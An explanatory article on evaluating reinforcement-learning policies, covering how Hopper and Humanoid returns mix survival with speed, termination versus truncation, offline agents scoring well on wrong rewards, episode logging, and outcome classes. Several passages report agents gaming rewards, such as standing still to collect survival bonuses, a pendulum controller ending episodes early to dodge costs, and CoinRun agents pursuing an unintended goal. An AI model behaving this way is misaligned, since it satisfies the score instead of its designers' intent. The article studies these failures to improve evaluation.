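# Telling early termination from poor behaviour when evaluating reinforcement-learning policies

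## How episodes end, and what a return adds up

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation of something like a game, a road or a robot. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each situation. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to its end, and the return is the sum of the rewards collected in that episode.

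Researchers commonly judge a trained policy by its average return over a batch of test episodes. In many tasks, an episode can end long before its time limit because the agent has done something the designers treat as final, such as making a robot fall over or crashing a car. A low average can therefore come from episodes that end early or from full-length episodes in which the agent performs poorly. These problems need different fixes, and an evaluator who wants to tell them apart has to start with the rules for ending episodes.

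One technicality first. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, a study in which simulated characters learned to walk, kick and flip by imitating motion-capture clips, state the goal of training in the usual way: find the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Evaluators generally drop the discount (they set γ to 1) and add the rewards up as they come. "Return" without further comment means that plain sum.

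### A one-legged robot

Hopper is a standard test task from Gymnasium, an open-source library of environments. It is a flat, two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, and the agent moves it by applying torque at three joints. The documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, gives the reward for one step as

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

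The 1 is a survival bonus, added for each step on which the robot is still up, and it can make scores misleading. Forward speed is in metres per second. The last term is a control cost that discourages violent movements. Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so this term never subtracts more than 0.003 per step.

It helps to see what these terms come to over a whole episode. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, and forward speed is the distance covered in the step divided by that time. Summed over an episode, the speed term therefore pays 125 points for every metre travelled, however the robot paced itself. So

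return ≈ steps survived + 125 × metres travelled

with at most 3 points off for control in a full episode. A full episode is 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. A robot that stands still for all eight seconds collects about 1,000 points. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for the task, which works out at 1,000 points for staying up and 2,800 for covering 22.4 metres. (Since version 5 the step on which the robot falls no longer pays the bonus, so a fall at step 400 yields 399 bonuses. Earlier versions paid all 400.)

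An episode ends early if the hopper breaks any of three limits. The height of its torso, which starts at 1.25 metres, must stay above 0.7 metres. The torso must tilt less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, in either direction. The remaining entries of the state, the joint angles and the velocities, must stay between −100 and 100, presumably to catch a simulation that has become numerically unstable. An episode can therefore end before the hopper hits the ground, for example when it leans twelve degrees forward, although people usually call all of these endings "falling".

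The reward formula subtracts nothing for a fall. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as moving forward as fast as possible while avoiding falling down. The constraint against falling is implicit, enforced only by ending the episode. A hopper that moves at 2 metres per second and falls at step 400 loses the reward from 600 further steps at about 3 points each, or some 1,800 points.

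*CaT* (2024), a paper on legged robots, treats terminations as the end of future reward. *ReBound* (2026) writes out the same idea for driving, where if a collision ends the episode, the learned value of an action counts rewards only up to the first collision. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), the agent does not know the costs behind the decision to stop it and can learn only from the stops. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated lunar lander in which ending episodes changed what the policy learned, even with no penalty in the reward.

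Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) formally relate constraints to early termination in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. They start from a task in which the agent must maximise its return while keeping a separate total of costs below some bound. They then remove the constraint and instead send the agent to a dead-end state with a fixed reward as soon as it exceeds the bound. They prove that the best policy is the same in both versions, provided that the dead-end reward is low enough. In Hopper the dead end is worth zero, which deters falling only because the remaining steps would have earned positive reward.

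Sun and colleagues also call the no-falling rule in Hopper and similar tasks a "loose" constraint, meaning that the best policy for the reward alone would stay upright anyway. By contrast, a rule against touching lava on the shortest route to a goal changes which policy is best. This distinction applies to optimal policies, which evaluators rarely see. A loose constraint can still end most episodes for the policies they do evaluate.

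Some locomotion tasks have no such rule. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running figure whose reward is forward speed minus a control cost, with no survival bonus. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the task "never terminates", so an episode continues to step 1,000 even if the figure topples. Because every episode lasts the same number of steps (a fixed horizon), two policies can differ in return only through what they do in those steps. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) places Ant, Walker2D and Humanoid with Hopper among the tasks that end on a fall.

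### Termination and truncation

A Hopper episode can end because the robot broke a condition or because time ran out. In *Gymnasium*, the paper describing the library, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call the first termination and the second truncation. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, while truncation stops an episode at a chosen time even though it could have continued.

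Two kinds of episode ending are hard to classify. The first is a robot going out of bounds, which the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts as truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that such a boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. This classification makes sense for training but misleads in evaluation. The robot left the area because of how it moved, so the exit belongs with the falls, and truncation is better kept for time and budget limits set from outside. The second is reaching a time limit built into the task, such as the length of a match, which the Farama Foundation counts as termination. When measuring survival, an agent that reaches this limit has survived, even though the episode is recorded as terminated.

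The distinction matters for training because most algorithms learn a value function, an estimate of the return still to come from a given state. They improve it by bootstrapping, that is, by basing the estimate for one state partly on the estimate for the next. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out how this should work when the time limit is only a convenience of training. After a step that earns reward r and leads to a state s′, the value function should move towards

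r, if the episode terminated;

r + γ × value(s′), in all other cases, timeouts included.

A fallen hopper can earn no more reward, so the value target for its last step is just the reward r. A hopper stopped in mid-stride by the time limit at step 1,000 would have kept earning reward. Code that treats the timeout as a fall gives that stride no credit for future reward, but gives the same stride at step 500 credit for everything that follows, so the value estimate settles somewhere between the two and is wrong for both.

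Pardo and colleagues measured the damage on Hopper by training agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm, on 300-step episodes and testing them on episodes of up to a million steps. Agents trained with the correct rule did far better than those trained without it, including some that had trained on full 1,000-step episodes. An agent trained with the correct rule on episodes of only 200 steps still learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Reda and colleagues found clear gains with a different algorithm and physics simulator, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes reach the time limit more readily.

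If the time limit is part of the task, the remedy is to give the agent the remaining time as an input. Under a 300-step limit, the time-aware Hopper agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end, in what Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but under the limit it counts as having survived and covered a very good distance. Whether a policy "survives" therefore depends partly on where the limit is set. Towers and colleagues make the same point with a race over a fixed number of laps, where a car that would crash just after the finish line loses nothing if crossing the line terminates the episode.

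For years the software made it easy to confuse the two endings. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used a single signal, "done", for both and recorded the cause in a separate field that many users did not know about. In July 2022 its maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is another common algorithm) and found that only one handled the difference correctly. Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", which are the first things an evaluator should log. The problem persists, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks this distinction as the most consequential implementation detail.

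### When a short episode is good news

Towers and colleagues define termination to include success as well as failure, and a standard example of success is an agent reaching its goal. In such tasks, better policies tend to have shorter episodes.

Some tasks have both kinds of ending. In Queue of Cars, a toy problem that Pardo and colleagues devised, the agent drives a car stuck behind a slow line of traffic, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car up one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it up one slot but a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. Reaching the exit also ends the episode and earns the only reward, one point.

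A driver who always overtakes will, given enough time, get through in about 35% of runs, or (8/9)⁹, and crash in the rest. No successful run can take fewer than nine steps. If the time limit is longer than that, episodes shorter than nine steps are all crashes, somewhat longer ones are a mix of crashes and successes, and those that reach the time limit end with the car still on the road. Crashes and timeouts both have a return of zero.

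Whether an agent gains or loses by ending an episode early depends on the rewards it forgoes. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that isolates this effect. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in the first task, so the best policy is to keep moving between the first two states, and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to end the episode at once. The tasks are otherwise identical, so the sign of the reward alone makes a short episode bad in the first and good in the second.

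Episode length is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also knows what ended the episode. In the sense that matters for Hopper, "early termination" means that an episode ended before the time limit because the agent broke a terminal constraint. This includes the fall and the collision but not the exit.

### Why designers cut episodes short

Designers stop the episode when the hopper falls, rather than letting it lie there until the eight seconds are up, mainly to help training. Peng and colleagues end an episode when a part of the character such as the torso or head touches the ground, and the character earns zero reward for the remaining time. This discourages falling and also improves the data. Early in training, the character falls constantly, and once down it can rarely get back to the motion it was performing. Without the cutoff, most of the data would show it struggling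 on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity on states from which there is little to learn.

To test this, Peng and colleagues trained policies with and without early termination. They then scored every policy from a fixed starting state with early termination switched off, so that it could not bias the comparison. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible return, the backflip scored 0.791 when trained with early termination and 0.379 without it. The spinkick scored 0.848 and 0.358. Walking hardly changed, at 0.980 and 0.974. Without early termination, training could get stuck on a character that fell over and mimed the motion on the ground. Most of these figures come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues saw consistent behaviour when they repeated runs. The gaps for the acrobatic skills are also large.

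Sun and colleagues also argue that early termination can make training more efficient, because an agent that stops at the edge of the forbidden region does not have to learn its way around inside it. The larger the region, the more training this can save. However, the agent then sees only a small part of the state space, and *CaT* points out that it does not learn to recover from a violation. *CaT* proposes ending future rewards only with some probability, which rises with the size of the violation.

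Hopper's rule either ends the episode or has no effect, and by default it applies in testing as well as training. Peng and colleagues also kept the cutoff on when scoring policies for their main results. Early termination exists largely to make learning easier, but in these cases it also affects the score, so a low return can reflect either of two failures. A policy fails by early termination when it breaks a terminal constraint and its episodes end before the time limit. It fails by poor behaviour when it acts badly in whatever steps it gets.

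## Why one return score cannot show which failure occurred

Take a batch of N test episodes with M steps between them and a total reward of G. The mean return is G/N, and it always splits into two factors:

G/N = (M/N) × (G/M)

mean return = mean episode length × reward per step

A return score is the product of mean episode length, which early termination lowers, and reward per step, which poor behaviour lowers. Many different pairs produce the same score. For example, a Hopper robot can score 1,500 by moving at 2 metres per second and earning 3 points a step until it falls at step 500, after travelling 8 metres. It can also score 1,500 by moving at half a metre per second for all 1,000 steps and travelling only 4 metres.

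Mean return equals mean episode length times reward per step only if the evaluator calculates reward per step by dividing total reward by total steps across all episodes. Suppose one episode lasts 100 steps at 1 point a step and another lasts 900 steps at 3 points a step. The mean return is 1,400 and the mean length is 500, so the pooled rate is 2.8. Averaging the two episodes' rates instead gives 2, and 500 × 2 is only 1,000. The 400-point difference arises because the longer episode also earned more per step, which is common in locomotion.

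High returns are less ambiguous. If no policy earns more than about 4 points a step, a Hopper return of 3,600 requires at least 900 steps on average, so the robot must be both fast and stable. A return of 1,500 requires only 375 steps, so the robot could have moved fast and fallen early, or stayed upright and moved slowly.

### A humanoid that stands still

Humanoid is a three-dimensional task related to Hopper, in which the body has a torso, two arms and two legs. The version researchers used in 2018 gave a survival bonus of 5 points per step. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) pointed out that a humanoid standing still for 1,000 steps therefore scores 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it falls forward at the very end, it scores slightly more than 5,000.

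At the time, researchers often compared algorithms by how many episodes each needed to reach a threshold return. Gu and colleagues set the Humanoid threshold at 2,500, which a robot could reach by standing for 500 steps and then falling over. Rajeswaran and colleagues set it at 5,280, only 280 points more than a robot would earn by standing still for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues considered neither threshold meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000.

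A policy that scores above the 6,000 threshold must do more than stand still, but its robot may still fall before the episode ends. The best policies in the same paper averaged over 11,500 points, or about 11.5 per step if they lasted the full episode. A humanoid running at that rate would pass 6,000 at around step 520 and could then fall.

The bonus also affected training. Mania and colleagues were testing a simple method that randomly changes the weights of a linear policy and moves towards the changes that score well. With the bonus in place, the search settled on policies that kept the robot standing still for a thousand steps, because a robot must risk falling to learn to walk, and it loses the bonus whenever it falls early. They subtracted the bonus during training and kept the standard reward for evaluation.

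They also found that the returns of slightly altered copies of a policy spread out as training went on, enough to make unscaled updates about a thousand times larger by iteration 300. This happened because a small change to a high-scoring policy could make it fall early. A fall lowers the return more when the gait is good, because each lost step would have added more reward, so a few falls can reduce a fast policy's average return to that of a slow one.

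### Good scores from wrong rewards

Li and colleagues ran the most thorough study of how survival can be mistaken for skill. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps without acting in the environment during training. Each recorded step includes a reward, and the algorithm is supposed to use these rewards to find a policy better than the one that made the recordings.

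They replaced the rewards with all zeros in one version, random numbers between 0 and 1 in another, and the true rewards with their signs flipped in a third. They trained five algorithms on each version. ATAC and PSPI are designed to be provably pessimistic about anything the data do not cover. IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners. The decision transformer predicts actions from a target return and does not explicitly maximise anything. For comparison, they used behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards.

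The locomotion recordings came from *D4RL* (2020), a standard collection of offline datasets. Li and colleagues used Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, each with five datasets. The "random" data come from an untrained policy, the "medium" data from a partly trained one and the "expert" data from a well-trained one. "Medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data, and "medium-replay" contains the data collected while training the medium policy. Li and colleagues trained ten policies from different random seeds for each combination of algorithm, dataset and reward, and tested each policy over 50 episodes with the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, including those for tuning and a set of robot-arm tasks.

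Scores in this benchmark run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert. On the medium Hopper data, the recorded episodes scored 44.3 and behaviour cloning scored 53.3. ATAC scored 84.8 when trained with the true reward. It scored higher with zero rewards (94.0), random rewards (92.3) and flipped rewards (91.5), which represent the opposite of the goal.

Episode lengths explain much of this. ATAC's policies lasted 808 steps on average when trained on the true reward and between 997 and 1,000 steps when trained on wrong ones. In the medium Hopper recordings, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, because the policy fell in nearly all of its bad episodes. Li and colleagues call this a length bias in the data. An algorithm that learns only to keep the episode going will score well on such a task, whatever reward it was trained on.

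They attribute the tendency to keep going to pessimism. An offline algorithm cannot try an unfamiliar action to see what happens, so a pessimistic one assigns low values to actions that lead outside the recorded data. When a recorded hopper falls, the recording stops. Little or no data therefore follows the states in which a hopper is tipping over, so the algorithm gives those states low values even if every reward in the data is zero. The policy learns to steer towards states from which the recordings continue. Behaviour cloning does not consider later states, so it copies a recorded action even where that action led to a fall twenty steps later.

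In a small grid-world example, the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, and the designers stopped every recorded trajectory that touched the lava. The recordings were poor, and behaviour cloning failed on them. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three wrong rewards. It subtracted a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of any action recorded n times.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct" and prove a general version of it. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data cover what the best policy would do, the algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, which is to maximise the reward in the data while staying within the recorded states and actions. The reward then matters only for choosing among policies that meet this constraint. The paper calls a dataset 1/ε-positively biased if, for any reward in a given class, every solution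 of the constrained problem comes within ε of the best possible true return. When ε is very small, the choice of reward from that class hardly affects the true return.

The same theorem implies that a policy trained only on safe data should stay safe. To test this, they took 16 navigation datasets that record a separate safety cost, deleted every step with a non-zero cost, and ran ATAC and PSPI unchanged on the remaining data. Results were mostly comparable to those of specialised safe-learning algorithms, but safety costs reached almost six times the permitted level in the tasks that involve driving in circles.

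If length bias is responsible, the effect should disappear in HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early. On its medium data, ATAC scored 51.2 with the true reward and between 41.4 and 43.1 with the wrong ones, close to the 42.2 of behaviour cloning. On medium-expert data, it scored 91.5 with the true reward and at most 46.4 with the wrong ones. On expert data, however, wrong rewards still gave scores above 92, because a policy that stays close to an expert's recorded behaviour performs like the expert.

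Hopper's medium-replay data are an intermediate case. They come from many versions of a policy and include several ways of staying upright, some without moving forward. ATAC scored 101.5 on these data when trained with the true reward and between 48.1 and 77.2 when trained with wrong rewards.

Two features of the experiments complicate the comparison. The tuning procedure tried up to four settings for each dataset and reward and kept the one with the best true score, so the true reward helped select even the policies trained on wrong rewards. Li and colleagues also deleted the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2D data before training on wrong rewards, since otherwise a policy could stay "within the data" by falling. To check the effect, they deleted the falls while keeping the true reward. ATAC and PSPI generally changed little, although ATAC's score on the random Hopper data rose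 from 5.6 to 18.8. On medium-replay, IQL's score dropped from 61.0 to 6.1 and CQL's from 79.7 to 4.4. The poor results of IQL and CQL with wrong rewards may therefore be due as much to the missing falls as to the rewards.

### The wrong-reward control

Li and colleagues suggest that anyone testing an offline algorithm should also train it on wrong rewards, to see how much of its score depends on the reward at all. They turn this control into an estimate of the bias in a dataset:

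estimated bias = J\* / max(J\* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

J\* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on each kind of wrong reward. With normalised scores and J\* set to 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium Hopper data, 1.9 for medium-replay and 1.7 for the medium HalfCheetah data. The resulting estimate is infinite if even the worst of the three policies matches the best possible return.

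Later work on preference-based learning has adopted the control. These algorithms first infer a reward function from comparisons between pairs of recorded clips, and researchers cannot judge the inferred reward on a dataset that yields high scores with any reward. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same three wrong rewards to check its datasets. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) then chose those datasets because algorithms could not learn from them with random or constant rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores for both zeroed and true rewards in every task, and on most tasks these are lower and upper bounds for the learned policies' scores.

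The control shows whether a good score required the reward, but it does not separate survival from quality of behaviour because it is still calculated from returns. ATAC's estimate is about 13 for the expert HalfCheetah data and 12 for the medium Hopper data, even though the high score reflects good imitation in HalfCheetah and much of it reflects not falling in Hopper.

### Four Hopper policies

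Li and colleagues also report mean episode lengths, which makes it possible to separate the two factors in their scores. The scores have to be converted first. *D4RL* defines them as

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

For Hopper, both *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) list a random return of −20.27 and an expert return of 3,234.3, so the raw return is −20.27 plus 32.55 times the normalised score. Dividing the normalised score itself by the episode length would give a meaningless rate, because a score of zero does not correspond to a return of zero.

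The table shows four of the policies. Lengths and scores are averages over ten seeds, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Algorithm | Hopper data | Reward in training | Mean length (steps) | Score | Return | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | medium-replay | true | 1,000 | 101.5 | 3,283 | 3.28 |
| Behaviour cloning | medium | not used | 540.5 | 53.3 | 1,714 | 3.17 |
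| CQL | medium | random | 447.2 | 36.9 | 1,181 | 2.64 |
| PSPI | medium-replay | negated | 1,000 | 31.0 | 989 | 0.99 |

Subtracting the survival bonus of 1 from the last column gives the average speed in metres per second. ATAC's policy moves at about 2.3 metres per second and never falls. Behaviour cloning moves nearly as fast, at 2.2, but on average falls a little over halfway through an episode. Its score is about half of ATAC's, so from the score alone it might seem much slower.

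CQL and PSPI have similar scores, but their policies behave very differently. CQL's policy moves at about 1.6 metres per second and on average lasts less than half the episode. PSPI's policy lasts all 1,000 steps and ends up, on average, roughly 9 centimetres behind where it began. Its return is almost exactly the survival bonus. That is consistent with standing still, although hopping on the spot would give the same return, since the speed term adds up to the net distance covered. Staying in place also makes sense given PSPI's training, because the flipped reward penalises forward movement and pessimism keeps the robot from falling.

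CQL's averages are less certain than the others, with standard errors of 97 steps and 9.8 points of score, compared with at most 1.2 steps and 0.2 points for the other three policies. So CQL's ten training runs must have differed widely, and some may have fallen almost at once while others lasted much longer. With errors this large, the scores do not establish that CQL's policy is better than PSPI's.

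The same conversion changes how to interpret ATAC's scores on the medium data, which were 94.0 with zero rewards and 84.8 with true ones. The policy trained on true rewards earned 3.39 points a step for 808 steps, and the policy trained on zero rewards earned 3.04 a step for 1,000. The true reward produced a faster hopper, but the extra speed did not make up for its falls. The contrast is starker on the random Hopper data, where ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the flipped one. The higher-scoring policy earned 1.01 points a step for 959 steps, which is again about what a motionless robot would earn. The lower-scoring policy moved at about 1 metre per second and fell after 79 steps.

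### Adding a constant to the reward

Normalising the scores does not change the order of the policies, because it shifts and scales every return in the same way. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step is different. It changes each policy's mean return to

return + c × mean length

so policies with longer episodes gain more. If policy A lasts longer than policy B but has a lower return, A overtakes B once c exceeds

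(return of B − return of A) / (length of A − length of B)

For the PSPI and CQL policies, this is 192 / 553, or about 0.35. If Hopper's designers had set the survival bonus at 1.4 points instead of 1, the robot that goes nowhere would have scored higher than the one that moves.

The next table gives the returns of the same four policies under different survival bonuses. The behaviour is identical in every column, and only the scoring changes. (Policies trained with these bonuses might have learned to behave differently.)

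| Policy | Bonus −2.5 | Bonus 0 | Bonus 1 (standard) | Bonus 2 | Bonus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | −217 | 2,283 | 3,283 | 4,283 | 7,283 |
| Behaviour cloning | −177 | 1,174 | 1,714 | 2,255 | 3,876 |
| CQL | −385 | 733 | 1,181 | 1,628 | 2,969 |
| PSPI | −2,511 | −11 | 989 | 1,989 | 4,989 |

With no survival bonus, the return measures distance, and PSPI's policy scores slightly below zero. With a bonus of 2 it overtakes CQL, and with a bonus of 5, the value used in Humanoid, it also beats behaviour cloning by more than 1,000 points. Each bonus sets how much survival counts relative to distance, so none of them is neutral. At the standard value, one second upright counts as much as one metre travelled, but someone who cares more about falls or about speed could reasonably choose a different value.

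In HalfCheetah, with its fixed horizon, a constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves the ranking alone.

### When every step costs points

In the column for a bonus of −2.5, most steps earn a negative reward. ATAC's policy is faster than behaviour cloning's and never falls, but it now scores lower because it keeps losing points for another 460 steps. The untrained policy that recorded the random Hopper data scores higher than all four, because it falls after 22 steps and loses only about 59 points.

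Training can also find this loophole. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) examined a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The controller applies a torque of θ times the pendulum's angle from the vertical, so θ alone defines the policy, and one curve shows how good every possible policy is. The penalty at each step is the squared angle plus the weighted square of the torque.

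Without early termination, the best value of θ is about −0.1. There is also a false optimum near zero, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Ending the episode when the pendulum tilts more than 2 radians (115 degrees) removes that false optimum, because the pendulum can no longer reach the hanging position. But early termination also creates a new local optimum at θ = 0.5, where the controller drives the pendulum past the limit and so stops costs from accumulating. An optimiser that starts nearby can get stuck there.

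Hämäläinen and colleagues describe three ways to keep negative rewards from encouraging early termination. The designer can penalise termination, add a bonus for every step that does not end the episode, or replace the negative rewards with rewards that are always positive. For the last option they used e^(−angle²) plus a weighted e^(−torque²), which is largest when the pendulum is upright and the motor is idle. They thought earlier work had underemphasised the danger of combining termination with negative rewards. A reward function learned from data can have the same kind of sign bias without anyone having chosen it.

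Negative rewards are appropriate when the episode ends in success. Li and colleagues also trained agents on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and pushing buttons. The original tasks give a reward between 0 and 10 at each step and run for 500 steps even if the arm succeeds early. They ended episodes on success and rescaled the reward to lie between −1 and 0. If they had kept the positive rewards, an arm that finished early would have lost the rewards from all its remaining steps, and staying near the goal could have produced a higher return than reaching it.

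Their wrong-reward experiments recreated that perverse incentive. The random and flipped rewards in these tasks are never negative, so failed episodes had the highest returns in the data. ATAC and PSPI still matched or beat behaviour cloning on most tasks. In a peg-insertion task, behaviour cloning succeeded in 58% of trials, ATAC with the true reward in 82% and ATAC with the flipped reward in 92%. Success rates, unlike returns, do not change when someone adds a constant to the reward.

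## Recording how and when each episode ended

Calculating a success rate requires a record of how each episode ended, but evaluation code often discards that information. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, has an evaluation function that runs ten episodes by default and reports the mean and standard deviation of their returns, according to its *Evaluation Helper*. On request, the function lists each episode's return and length. An evaluator can infer from a length of 412 steps that a hopper's episode ended early, but not whether the hopper leaned too far or sank too low.

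### The episode log

A better record has one row per episode, beginning with the random seed and the starting state. Hopper adds a random offset of at most 0.005 to each starting position and velocity, and the seed determines the offsets. If each policy is tested on the same sequence of seeds, the evaluator can compare policies from the same starting states. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks that require memory, fixes a start seed and 50 episodes per task for this reason. Its simulator is deterministic given a seed, so another group can reproduce the starting states.

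Running many environments in parallel can change an episode's results, because environments that share one random-number generator draw from it in a different order than a single environment would. *ReForge* (2026), a paper on video-streaming algorithms, avoids this by computing each random number from the seed, the environment's index, the episode number and the position within the episode. With this method, four rule-based agents got identical results in all 200 episodes of each scenario, whether the environments ran in parallel or one after another.

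The record should also include the episode's length, the "terminated" and "truncated" flags, and the condition that ended the episode. Gymnasium uses one flag for all of Hopper's limits, so the evaluator has to test each limit against the last state. The observations alone are not quite enough for this, because they clip velocities to between −10 and 10, while the ending rule applies a limit of 100 to the unclipped values. A velocity violation therefore never appears in the observations. Logging a separate yes or no for each condition is safest, since a hopper can break the height and tilt limits on the same step. If a hopper falls on step 1,000, both flags are true, and the episode should count as a fall.

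The log should also hold the sum of each reward component, so that the evaluator can rescore the episodes under a different survival bonus without rerunning them. Hopper has reported its three components separately since version 5. Older logs need some care because this family of tasks had bugs. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists them, including a control-cost field that sometimes contained the contact cost and sometimes lacked its weight.

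Finally, the evaluator should save the states from the end of each episode, perhaps the last 50 steps, which is 0.4 seconds in Hopper. These states help to distinguish a stumble from a slow lean. Hopper's observations leave out the horizontal position, so the evaluator has to get it from the separate information the environment returns at each step.

Here is an invented log of eight Hopper episodes. Height and tilt are those of the torso in the last state.

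| Seed | Length | Ending | Survival bonus | Forward reward | Control cost | Return | Height (m) | Tilt (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | time limit | 1,000 | 2,250 | 2 | 3,248 | 1.21 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 412 | tilt | 411 | 945 | 1 | 1,355 | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1,000 | time limit | 1,000 | 2,300 | 2 | 3,298 | 1.18 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1,000 | time limit | 1,000 | 15 | 1 | 1,014 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
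| 5 | 388 | tilt | 387 | 861 | 1 | 1,247 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1,000 | time limit | 1,000 | 2,200 | 2 | 3,198 | 1.20 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 455 | height | 454 | 1,020 | 1 | 1,473 | 0.69 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 1,000 | time limit | 1,000 | 31 | 1 | 1,030 | 1.24 | 0.00 |

The mean return is 1,983. Grouping the rows by outcome gives a more useful picture:

| Outcome | Episodes | Mean length | Mean return | Reward per step |
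|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit, travelled over 1 metre | 3 | 1,000 | 3,248 | 3.25 |
| Time limit, travelled under 1 metre | 2 | 1,000 | 1,022 | 1.02 |
| Tilted too far | 2 | 400 | 1,301 | 3.25 |
| Sank too low | 1 | 455 | 1,473 | 3.24 |

This policy has both problems. In three episodes it moved at full speed and fell, and in two it stood almost still until time ran out. Those two episodes have the lowest returns, but they would count as successes in a completion rate of five in eight.

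### Choosing outcome classes

Every episode should fall into exactly one class, and failures that need different fixes should go in different classes. It helps to write down the class definitions before looking at the scores. Because the log includes detailed causes, an evaluator can merge classes later, but splitting a class recorded only as "failed" would mean rerunning the episodes.

*V-ICAL Bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn from video to act in interactive environments, sorts episodes into three classes. An episode is an "early success" if it meets the pass condition before the action budget runs out, an "early death" if a failure ends it before then, and "budget reached" otherwise. These classes show a difference between Seed-2.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-sol that episode length alone would have hidden. The two models had almost the same mean length, at 34.0 and 36.1 steps, and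 both had early deaths in about 36% of episodes. But Seed-2.1-Pro had early successes in 32.7% of episodes and GPT-5.6-sol in only 22.8%, because GPT-5.6-sol more often used up its budget.

"Budget reached" is less clear-cut, because it includes runs that pass on the last action and its meaning depends on the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 60% of runs ended in early death and none in early success. The other 40% reached the budget, which is presumably the aim in a balancing task.

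Labelling how each episode ended can also reveal failures other than early termination. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested a low-cost robot arm on picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket within 30 seconds. Each attempt got one label: success, never started, never located the ball, grip failed, or another failure. After training on 200 demonstrations, the models SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. Counting only attempts in which the arm left its rest position, they succeeded in 71% and 73%. Almost all of the difference therefore came from SmolVLA's failure to start moving, and improving its grip would have done little to close the gap. Human labellers also make mistakes, and a check against the camera recordings led to corrections in 27 of 1,340 labels.

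### Missing the coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game with the coin always at the far right. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ran past it to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent still acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward, so an agent that dies gets the same return, zero, as one that crosses the whole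 level without touching the coin.

They counted two outcomes. In a "failure of capability", the agent dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. They measured how often this happened on the training levels. In goal misgeneralization, the agent misses the coin but reaches the end. They measured this on the test levels, where the coin is in a random place. These measurements are enough to show that the agents were competent and still missed the coin. But the two frequencies come from different episodes, so they cannot go into one outcome table, and deaths on the test levels have no category of their own. The first category also combines deaths, which end the episode early, with getting stuck, which lasts until the time limit.

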